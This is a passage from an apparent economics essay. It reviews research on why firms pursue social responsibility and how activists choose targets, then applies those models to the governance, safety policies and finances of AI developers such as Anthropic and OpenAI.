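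The study's weak point is its measure of pressure. A concern may reflect harm that a company did even if nobody campaigned about it, and other researchers have used the same concerns to measure irresponsible conduct. Suppose Cedar spills solvent into a river and then pays for a park to improve its image. KLD might record both a concern and a strength, so pressure and CSP would seem to rise together even if no activist had contacted Cedar. A count of demands, protests and boycotts would be a more convincing measure.

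### Inferring a motive from profit

Baron and his co-authors also inferred motives from the relation between CSP and financial performance. Among firms that sell to consumers, CSP rose with financial performance. They took this as a sign that managers treat CSP as a perquisite, a benefit they enjoy at the company's expense when it can afford one. Among industrial firms, CSP fell as financial performance improved, which they took as a sign of moral management.

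The reasoning is presumably that managers give up luxuries when money is short but still follow their consciences. Taken literally, though, this predicts that a moral firm's CSP won't depend on its profit. In the warm-glow formula, Birch removes m/c whether it has had a good year or a bad one. Something else must explain why CSP was higher in industrial firms with weaker finances. For example, they may have been trying to repair their reputations or forestall campaigns.

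The result for consumer firms also has other possible explanations. Birch's owner might find it easier to give up $4 million when the company earns $40 million than when it earns $5 million, even if her motive is moral in both years. Conversely, a manager who loves opera might keep giving to the opera house through a recession. Tobin's q is also an imperfect measure of how much a company can spend on good causes, because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn, and a company with excellent prospects can have very little cash.

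The relation between financial performance and CSP also changed from one version of the study to the next, while the evidence for soft targets did not:

| Version | CSP when financial performance was better | Pressure when CSP was better |
|---|---|---|
| Draft using data from 1992 to 2004 | Higher | Higher |
| Draft using data from 1996 to 2004 | Higher | Higher |
| April 2009 version | No different | Higher |
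| Published paper, 2011 | Lower | Higher |

Two drafts interpreted the same positive relation differently. The draft with the longer period reports limited support for the perquisite explanation and stronger support for moral motivation, while the other describes the relation as consistent with a perquisite. By April 2009 the relation had disappeared from the full sample, and in 2011 it was negative. Better methods or a different sample may explain the changes, but a conclusion about moral motivation shouldn't depend so heavily on either.

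An industry can also show no average effect even though it contains both types of firm. If half of its companies are like Alder, whose CSP pays for itself, and half are like Birch, whose CSP reduces profit, the two effects may cancel out. Baron and his co-authors acknowledge that finding no overall relation doesn't rule out a causal one in an individual firm.

### Inferring a motive from competition

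If firms use CSP to distinguish themselves from rivals, they should do more of it when competition increases. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló used this idea in *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (2010) to test whether CSP is strategic. As Bastianutti reports, they argued that morally motivated CSP should not depend on how competitive an industry is.

They found that firms in more competitive industries had better social ratings and polluted less, and that ratings improved when imports took a larger share of the market. Firms within a competitive industry also differed more from one another, which fits the idea that some paint makers go solvent-free while others compete on price. If competition pushed conscientious firms down to the standard of the least ethical one, firms should have become more alike.

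The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A 2008 working paper estimated that doubling competition would raise an average company's rating by between 184 and 800 percent. Even the lower figure is hard to believe.

Baron and his co-authors found no effect of competition on either CSP or pressure after they controlled for unobserved differences among firms. Such differences can be mistaken for an effect of competition. Suppose clothing retailers face more competition than steel makers, but have better ratings only because shoppers pay more attention to clothing retailers. Someone comparing the two industries could wrongly conclude that competition improves ratings. Comparing each firm with itself over time avoids this mistake, but competition changes slowly in most industries, so this method may miss a real effect.

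A sudden change in competition provides a better test. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) studied 34 large cuts in American import tariffs, which made it easier for foreign manufacturers to compete with domestic ones. It compared 254 affected firms with similar firms in industries without such cuts, before and after the change. The affected firms increased their CSR more, as measured by KLD strengths.

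Flammer looked at changes within firms, so stable differences between them can't explain her result. To address the possibility that governments had cut tariffs in industries that were already changing, she also considered only cuts made under large international trade agreements, which a single industry would find harder to influence, and the result held. Some caution is still warranted because the tariffs were already low, with the average cut taking them from 2.6 to 1.3 percent of the value of imports.

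The details of the result suggest a strategic motive. The increase was larger in firms that sold to consumers, and it was concentrated on customers and employees, who can reward a company directly, rather than on the environment or society at large. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* extends the evidence to 48 countries between 2002 and 2015. Stronger competition again led to more CSR, especially where social norms favoured treating others fairly and protecting the environment.

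These studies are good evidence that firms add some CSP for strategic reasons, but they reveal little about the motives for the CSP that firms were already providing. If a tariff cut makes Alder remove another 100 tonnes of solvent and Birch changes nothing, the average removed rises by 50 tonnes. Birch may still have been removing its original 400 tonnes for moral reasons. A finding of no effect would not have proved that firms were moral either, since in theory moral conduct is independent of competition only under particular conditions.

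### Measuring what managers value

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring managers' own characteristics. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2012), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?*, found that American firms had higher KLD ratings when their founders, chief executives and directors were Democrats rather than Republicans. Ratings were also higher at firms headquartered in Democratic-leaning states. The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that a company in such a state may have liberal customers and workers who reward CSP, and its board may choose a liberal chief executive to please them.

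In 2013 Chin, Hambrick and Treviño studied 249 chief executives, measuring their political leanings by their donations in the ten years before they took the job, so the donations could not have been a response to it. Liberal chief executives improved their firms' CSR more than conservative ones did, and the difference was greater when the chief executive had more power. We would expect this if the chief executives' values affected the company, although a board could still have chosen them for those values.

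Chin and her co-authors also found that CSR under liberal chief executives depended less on the firm's recent performance. This somewhat supports the assumption that conviction makes CSP less sensitive to profit, using a measure of values that doesn't come from the firm's accounts. But liberal politics is an imperfect measure of conscience, since a conservative manager may feel just as strongly about helping others and do so in ways that a rating agency doesn't count.

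Cronqvist and Yu reported in 2017 that large American companies whose chief executives had daughters scored about 9 percent higher on CSR than the median firm. The difference was largest for diversity but extended to the environment and the treatment of employees. Boards are unlikely to have considered daughters when choosing a chief executive, but having a daughter is not entirely random, because larger families are more likely to include one. With equal odds for each birth, the chance is 50 percent with one child and 87.5 percent with three. Cronqvist and Yu therefore also looked at whether the first child was a girl, which doesn't depend on how many children followed.

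A chief executive's daughter doesn't change what customers will pay for the company's products, so the finding is hard to explain by profit alone. But having a daughter might change a manager's beliefs rather than his values. For example, he might come to think that promoting women is profitable, which would make the resulting policy strategic. That explanation seems less natural for environmental measures.

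In a 2013 working paper, *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, Cheng, Hong and Shue studied how firms' social performance changes when managers bear more of the cost. A 2003 dividend tax cut let managers who owned shares keep more of each dollar their companies paid out. Social performance then fell more at firms where managers owned a moderate stake than at firms where they owned very little or a great deal. The tax cut hardly mattered to managers with tiny stakes, and those with very large stakes were already paying for most of their generosity.

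The hired manager at Birch, who loses one cent for each dollar the company loses, would behave the same way. If her share of the loss rose to 1.25 cents, she would remove 320 tonnes of solvent instead of 400. A larger stake would not change what Alder's manager does, because removing the solvent increases Alder's profit.

Cheng and his co-authors therefore have some of the best evidence that managers value CSP apart from its effect on profit. They also found that social performance grew more slowly after shareholders narrowly passed proposals to strengthen corporate governance, which suggests that closer supervision had a similar effect to a larger stake. However, the evidence doesn't distinguish Birch's managers from the opera lover, because both would spend less if spending cost them more. Telling them apart would require checking which causes they protected when they made cuts.

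### Good firms as targets

King and McDonnell tested whether a good image protects a company from boycotts or makes it a more likely target. According to Sharon Gilad's review of the study in Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, they measured CSR by counting a firm's announcements about it in the six months before a boycott. Firms that made more announcements were more likely to be boycott targets, as were firms with better reputations.

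Gilad was not surprised by the result for reputation, because reputation mostly reflects commercial success and activists look for prominent targets. She found the result for announcements more troubling, since it suggests that irresponsible firms escape pressure, unless announcements are a poor guide to what firms do. The exception matters because a company that announces ten small donations would seem more responsible by this measure than Birch, whose managers might remove 400 tonnes of solvent without announcing it.

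The same two researchers had already shown that boycotts can cause such announcements. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 activist calls to boycott publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. It matched each target with another large company that had a similar reputation and had issued a similar number of press releases about its good works. In the six months after the boycott began, the targets' average rose from 2.4 releases to 3.4, while the matched companies' average fell from 2.6 to about 2.4.

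The targets' new press releases were about unrelated good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, and none mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King think the aim was to dilute the bad publicity without acknowledging the complaint. Neither the length of the releases nor the size of the donations they described increased. Companies responded more when newspapers covered the boycott heavily. Companies with excellent reputations also tended to respond more, except those that had already publicized many good works, perhaps because they felt safe.

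This makes the link between announcements and later boycotts harder to interpret. In the 2013 study, past boycotts strongly predicted new ones. Suppose activists boycott Cedar in January, Cedar issues several positive press releases in the spring, and activists boycott it again in July. The releases would seem to have attracted the July boycott, even though the original dispute led to both. McDonnell and King also note that a company may issue more releases when it expects a boycott. Researchers need to account for earlier conflict before they can treat announcements as a cause of targeting.

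Newspaper data may also exaggerate the link between reputation and boycotts. McDonnell and King drew their sample of boycotts from six national newspapers, which tend to give more coverage to boycotts of prominent companies. If boycotts of obscure companies go unreported, researchers who rely on the press will overestimate how much activists prefer famous ones.

Amer and Bonardi drew on a wider range of sources for their study of large British companies, including activists' own reports and newsletters. Good performers were again the most frequent targets. After attacks on other companies, the middle third of firms improved by an estimated 5.8 points and the bottom third by 1 point. The estimate for the bottom third was so imprecise that an improvement of 5 points would also be compatible with the data, so the contrast between the two groups is less clear than these estimates suggest. They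 also ranked companies by their median score over the whole period, so a company's response to an attack could have affected which third it was in.

The study found a response regardless of the size or environmental rank of the company activists had attacked. This weakens the case for attacking leaders in order to influence everyone else, although the strength of the response may have varied with the target.

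Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, collected 8,054 media and online criticisms of 451 multinational companies between 2006 and 2009, leaving out boycotts and other organized campaigns. Companies were more likely to attract criticism if they had higher sales, a famous brand, or a place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which lists companies that its compilers rate highly for sustainability. Since all the companies came from a list of very large and admired firms, the study can't show how critics treat small or unknown ones.

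However, activists do not always prefer to target good firms. Breitinger and Bonardi cite a 2004 study by Rehbein, Waddock and Graves of 1,944 shareholder resolutions on labour and the environment at 600 American firms. Companies with worse social performance received more resolutions. Sponsors of a resolution need investors to vote for a change, so evidence of a serious problem may be more useful to them than a dramatic story. Activists' choice of target probably depends on whom they need to persuade.

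### Soft, visible or hypocritical

Activists might target a firm with a good record for three main reasons. The firm may give in easily, so activists expect a large concession for little effort. It may be visible, so a campaign against it will draw attention to their cause. Or it may have claimed to behave better than it does, so activists can embarrass it by exposing the difference.

Starbucks could be an example of any of them. Deborah James of Global Exchange gave the company's public claim to be responsible as the reason for targeting it, which combines visibility with hypocrisy. Starbucks may also have been soft, but James's reason would apply even if it was no more willing to concede than its competitors.

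An accusation that clashes with a company's image can matter even when activists expect little effect on sales. When the Earth Island Institute boycotted Heinz over dolphins killed by tuna fishers, the group's director did not claim the boycott would noticeably reduce the company's revenue. According to McDonnell and King, he thought the accusation would hurt because Heinz wanted to be seen as health-conscious and caring.

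The best evidence that activists choose soft targets concerns commercial weakness. Baron and his co-authors found more pressure on firms with weaker finances, which we would not expect if activists chose targets for their visibility or hypocrisy. Boston College's *Failure to maintain reputation increases firms' vulnerability to boycott threats* reports that companies struggling to maintain a good reputation face a greater threat of boycotts and may feel more pressure to concede. Greenpeace's Brent Spar campaign is also consistent with choosing soft targets. Breitinger and Bonardi cite an account in which Greenpeace concentrated on Shell's German subsidiary, rather than its British one, because it expected Germans to be more receptive.

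There is less evidence that activists seek out managers with a conscience. Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick reported in 2014 that employees of large American companies were more likely to form groups for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender staff when the chief executive was liberal. These employees seem to have thought a sympathetic chief executive made success more likely. But they were starting staff groups inside their own companies, which is very different from threatening a boycott.

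Boycott data are poorly suited to detecting moral softness, because firms that give in quietly never appear in them. The firms that do appear will be those that refused, or that activists wanted to attack in public whatever the firms offered. This makes visibility and hypocrisy more likely explanations for King and McDonnell's result than moral softness.

Softness also doesn't easily explain why members of the sustainability index attracted more everyday criticism. Breitinger and Bonardi observe that such criticism is usually anonymous and makes no specific demand. Critics who aren't asking for a concession have no particular reason to choose a company that would grant one. Softness could still matter if they were preparing for a later campaign, which Breitinger and Bonardi think is often the case.

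Amer and Bonardi give another reason to doubt that the best performers concede easily. They report that attacking a good environmental performer doesn't seem to change that company. But their environmental score covers many practices at once, so it could miss a concession on a single issue such as packaging.

When clean firms are better known than dirty ones, activists can appear to punish good conduct even if they don't consider conduct at all. Suppose 80 of 100 clean paint makers are well known, but only 20 of 100 dirty ones are. If activists target 20 percent of well-known firms and 5 percent of obscure ones, they will target 17 clean firms and 8 dirty ones, so a clean firm is more than twice as likely to face a campaign. Among equally well-known firms, clean and dirty ones face the same risk. Researchers therefore need to compare firms that are equally well known, and a firm's size is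 only a rough guide to how well known it is.

Measuring hypocrisy requires separate data on what firms do and what they say about it. King and McDonnell counted announcements, while Amer and Bonardi used a score for environmental performance, so neither study measured the difference between firms' words and their conduct. If hypocrisy is the main reason activists target good firms, they should rarely attack firms that behave well and keep quiet about it. The utilities that played down their environmental progress would be a useful comparison group.

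Changes that affect only one of the three characteristics would provide the clearest tests:

| Explanation | Change to look for | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Softness | A more sympathetic chief executive takes over, with little publicity | More demands, and larger concessions |
| Visibility | A merger puts a famous brand name on an obscure firm's products | More campaigns, whether the firm's conduct is good or bad |
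| Exposed hypocrisy | A leak reveals harmful conduct at a firm that has advertised its virtue | More campaigns than the same leak would cause at a firm that had claimed nothing |

The test for softness would be the hardest to carry out because it depends on demands that never became public. Activist groups have records of the companies they approached, what they asked for and what they received. These records would include firms that gave in before the dispute became public. A researcher with access to them could see whether groups approached sympathetic managers more often, and whether those managers conceded more than others who faced the same threat.

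## What makes an AI developer mission-driven, and how firmly

Researchers who study ordinary companies have to infer managers' values from clues such as their political donations, but some AI developers have written their values into legal documents. An AI developer is mission-driven if it professes a public purpose and has given that purpose some force in its charter or governance. A developer can meet this definition even if the purpose doesn't govern what it does.

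Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic's 2021 and 2026 statements of that benefit both describe goals that are hard to measure. Its 2021 charter promised humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (Willison, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before first selling shares to the public, instead gives the benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

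The duty to balance these interests is also hard to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million. Members of the public can't sue, even though the benefit is meant for them. Judges will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike.

The law therefore permits sacrifices of profit more than it requires them. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter lets directors weigh such doubts against the price. This gives a founder some of the protection that Birch needed against a buyer who would bring back the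 solvent.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

In addition to its legal form, Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts who would gain the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust now holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove most directors. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees can't. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management.

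The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they own. If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

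It is less clear who would win a conflict between the trustees and everyone else. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the charter that applied before the share sale and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

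If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have to choose directors whom the founders and employees will tolerate, so the override could shape the board even if no one ever uses it. However, it would be controlled by people who joined the company partly for its mission, rather than by outside investors.

The trust's majority has also been fragile. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, says the trust "kinda" elects a majority. In October, loops listed three directors appointed by the trust, three elected by shareholders and one empty trust seat. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the power to break ties.

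### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025, after a long dispute with critics and state officials, it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, who choose the chief executive.

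The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, obtained further conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. These conditions are closer to the fixed duty of Dogwood's managers than to a value that directors trade off against profit. A public official can also take the foundation to court, which gives the public a representative it lacks at Anthropic.

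The people applying these rules may still find it hard to keep them separate from the business. The foundation's board and the company's board began with almost the same members. The foundation also has more to spend on good causes when OpenAI's shares rise, so even purely altruistic directors could decide that a risky but profitable product does more good than harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

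A legal right to remove management can be hard to use, as the board of OpenAI's nonprofit found in November 2023. It dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff had an effective veto over the board's decision, though no charter gave them one. They may have trusted Altman's judgment more than the board's, but many of them also held shares that they were preparing to sell.

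### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders hold just over half the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in the document it gave investors in 2004, but ABC News notes that the motto wasn't legally binding.

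Meta is also an ordinary corporation, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. He has said he wants to give everyone "personal superintelligence", but the company's legal structure does not require it to put that aim ahead of profit.

Musk registered xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, but the company had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in early 2026. Outsiders can't infer much about a company's later behavior from a public purpose that its controlling owner can remove from the charter after a year.

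| Developer | Who can remove management | Who can sue over the mission | What ordinary shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board whose majority the trust elects | Shareholders with 2 percent or $2 million of stock | Vote, but the founders' share outweighs theirs |
| OpenAI | A board that the foundation appoints | Large shareholders, and attorneys general through the foundation | Press the directors, but not choose them |
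| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders control its board elections | Nobody, since no mission binds Alphabet | Propose resolutions that the founders can defeat |
| Meta | A board that Zuckerberg can replace | Nobody, for the same reason | Propose resolutions that Zuckerberg can defeat |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controls | Nobody, since xAI dropped its public benefit status | Appeal to Musk |

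Hart and Zingales wanted companies to ask shareholders what they value and let them vote on it. Ordinary shareholders could not win such a vote against the people in control at any of these five developers.

### Whose values count, and for how long

In the formula for a morally managed firm, m is the value that decision-makers put on a unit of good conduct. At Anthropic, m depends on the founders, the trustees, the directors whom the trustees elect, and the employees if they can help overrule the trust. At OpenAI it depends on the foundation's board and, judging by the events of 2023, on the staff. At Alphabet and Meta it depends on a few founders, and at xAI largely on Musk. A company can have a large m without a mission in its charter. For example, if Zuckerberg became deeply worried about the dangers of AI, he could change Meta's policy faster than Anthropic's trustees could change Anthropic's.

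The charter matters more when people leave. Anthropic's founder share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, though he considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Lichtenberg lists its four current members as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors, so the mission's future depends on each group appointing people who care about it.

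Fan and Nguyen, who compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. The committee would be clearly responsible for safety after the founders left, but its members would still need to value safety.

The people who decide how much profit to give up bear little of the cost, and Anthropic's trustees bear none. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, and Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10 percent. When Anthropic gives up a dollar of profit, the founders together lose about 10 cents. Each has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, so they would have kept only about 2 cents of that.

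This makes it cheaper for the founders to act on a moral motive, as it did for Birch's hired manager. But the pledge could also encourage them to pursue profit. If all seven planned to give their pledged shares to medical research, they might regard each dollar Anthropic gives up as 8 cents less for that research and 2 cents less for themselves.

Other investors bear most of the cost, and in theory, which of them pay depends on what they knew when they bought. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. If it did, Anthropic's earlier owners paid for the mission in advance through a lower share price, and later buyers have little reason to object.

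Investors may instead have assumed that the mission would never cost them much. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026. We can't infer from the successful sale whether buyers accepted the mission's cost or doubted there would be one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. If buyers believed the filing, a costly decision to hold back a model would surprise them, and Friedman's objection would regain much of its force.

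### Pressure from capital

Anthropic needs a lot of money to stay in business. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an updated filing of November 2, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

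Anthropic's spending commitments are a better measure of the pressure. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, it would lose revenue but still owe most of this money.

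Anthropic's backers also have some direct influence. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A fall in revenue could therefore cost Anthropic funding, even though Google has no ordinary vote at the company.

However, Anthropic isn't yet close to the break-even limit that forced Birch to use the solvent. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. That would cover about two years of payments at the rate due over the next 12 months. The company could afford an expensive safety decision, though perhaps not a long series of them.

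Anthropic's operating loss included a $2 billion charge for a program that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The program could be a sign of conscience, a way to recruit people who care about charity, or both. It differs from a safety measure because shareholders could have donated the money themselves, but they can't make Claude safer on their own.

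Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at length in the same filing about dangers to shareholders and said little about dangers to everyone else. The objection is a fair complaint about disclosure, but the filing's emphasis is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives because securities law requires companies to describe risks to investors.

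### A safety promise and its revisions

Anthropic's best-known commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which links the safeguards on a model to how dangerous the model could be. The policy defined AI safety levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised that if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. In the terms of the formal models, this was a duty, because the promise applied regardless of the cost to Anthropic or what its rivals did.

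Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, saying that a year's experience had shown where it needed more flexibility. The new version described the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards and gave the company more room to decide how to provide them. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such policies, lowered Anthropic's score because it thought the company had replaced precise commitments with more qualitative ones.

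In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that the standard no longer covered some employees who already had access to systems handling a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. About a week later, Anthropic applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticized the company for weakening the requirement just before it took effect. Anthropic could answer that it had adopted the level as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. Both points are true, and they suggest that the company was willing to adopt stronger safeguards but wanted to limit the burden they imposed.

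The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without a clear line, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

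The policy had begun as a duty and now looked more like reciprocal altruism, which depends on others doing their share. A self-interested firm might have made the same revision, since a promise to stop alone becomes more expensive as revenue grows. Kaplan's argument is sound if a pause by Anthropic would merely transfer customers and researchers to less careful companies. It is weaker if a pause would have alarmed governments or pressed rivals to follow, but nobody has tested whether it would.

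The length of a promise matters less than who can change it. Anthropic's board can revise the policy after consulting the trust. Outsiders could rely on the 2023 promise for less than two and a half years before the company withdrew its central part.

The revised policy may soon be tested. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a new warning to investors that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In other words, its AI may soon speed up AI research enough to trigger additional safety rules. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The rules would then apply to the work it thinks its survival depends on.

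### Whether the missions are sincere

Morley and colleagues presented the trust as an innovative answer to the question of whether corporate governance can keep AI development safe. They had helped to design it, so they were hardly neutral. Better support for their view comes from people who fear that mission guardians have too much power, since investors would have no reason to worry about guardians who couldn't cost them anything. Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, wrote a paper on what they call "Ben & Jerry's Risk", after the ice cream company. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians the power to override investors. One failed spectacularly, and the other two are OpenAI and Anthropic.

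*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that the governance structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety. This is compatible with Fried and Reiter's concern, because a board could be powerful enough to upset investors and still lack the knowledge or the will to stop a dangerous model.

Some critics think the missions mainly serve the companies' own interests. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that would favour it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, claimed the next month that Anthropic was using dubious studies to get openly available models regulated out of existence. Both had interests in the dispute, since Sacks opposed the regulation and LeCun's employer released such models. Their explanation is still plausible,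 because a company with large safety teams can meet strict rules more easily than a small rival.

There is more direct evidence that a mission helps with recruiting. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be fine to stop sharing the company's science eventually, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. He therefore saw openness partly as a way to attract staff, though he could still have been sincere about wanting everyone to benefit from AI, which he described as the real meaning of the "Open" in the company's name.

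Besley and Ghatak's model helps explain why the two readings are hard to separate. If researchers want an employer who shares their values, a mission attracts them only as long as they believe in it. A company that wants the recruiting advantage must give its staff a reason to believe in it, such as a trust or a share that lets employees vote on certain protections. Once those staff have enough influence, even managers who adopted the mission for strategic reasons may find it hard to abandon.

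Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic faced a test of this kind in early 2026, when it put its government business at risk by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is better evidence of conviction than any charter wording, although it also won Anthropic admirers among customers and potential recruits. The weakened scaling policy is evidence against conviction, since Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it might have hurt the company most.

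Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay for safety, which also complicates the charge that its mission is advertising. A company that used its mission only for show would have little reason to play it down, except to investors. The utilities that Kim and Lyon studied may also have been modest because of investors.

### When the mission requires staying ahead

Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so the company can't fulfil it by leaving the field. Its leaders have long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be among those with the most capable models. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, can support the same argument. Kreps warns that people in Silicon Valley can form "echo chambers" in which they come to think that whatever they are doing is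 good for humanity. Managers who want to grow for commercial reasons would find the argument for staying in the field convenient, but they may also believe it.

The demands a mission-driven developer will accept depend on whether its managers think meeting them would do good or harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a new model costs a developer $3 billion a month and that a campaign threatens to cost it $12 billion if it refuses to delay. A self-interested developer would accept a delay of up to four months. Managers who thought the delay would give researchers time to make the model safer, and valued each month at $1 billion, would accept up to six. Managers who thought the delay would let a reckless rival take the lead, and counted each month as $1 billion of moral damage, would accept only three.

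An activist seeking a delay would then get less from the mission-driven developer than from one that cared only about profit. The same managers might respond very differently to a demand that all the leading developers delay together. No rival would pull ahead, so they could count each month as a gain of $1 billion instead of a loss. They would also lose fewer customers, which might reduce the cost to $2 billion a month. Under the same $12 billion threat, they would accept a delay of up to 12 months. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing in a similar way. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too.

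## How pressure on AI developers has worked so far

Baron and others built their models with companies like Shell and Starbucks in mind. Applied to AI developers, the models predict who will campaign against whom, which threats will work and which demands will succeed. Campaigners, staff and governments have now put enough pressure on AI developers to allow a rough test of these predictions.

### What the models predict

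Suppose campaigners ask two developers, Elm and Fir, to let outside experts examine each new model for some weeks before release. Each week of delay costs either company $30 million (c). Elm is mission-driven, and its managers value each week of examination at $10 million (m) because it may catch a dangerous fault. Fir's managers care only about profit, so their m is zero. If a boycott would cost either company $60 million (h), the formula h/(c − m) gives two weeks of examination at Fir and three at Elm.

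Elm's staff may have joined for the mission. If refusing examination would also drive away researchers who would cost $40 million to replace, Elm will accept five weeks of it. Fir's staff joined for the pay and would not leave over a refusal. Good evidence in favor of examination could persuade Elm's managers to accept more than five weeks, but if they came to think the examiners would leak dangerous information, they would accept less than Fir.

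Some demands cost so little that either company should accept them. Suppose campaigners ask each company to promise to pause development if every other leading developer does too. A pause would cost $5 billion, but with only a 1 percent chance that all the others agree, the expected cost of the promise is $50 million. That is less than the boycott would cost, so Fir would make the promise as readily as Elm, and outsiders would learn almost nothing about either company's motive.

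| | Mission-driven developer | Profit-driven developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who presses it | Safety advocates and its own staff | Groups that can mobilize customers or governments |
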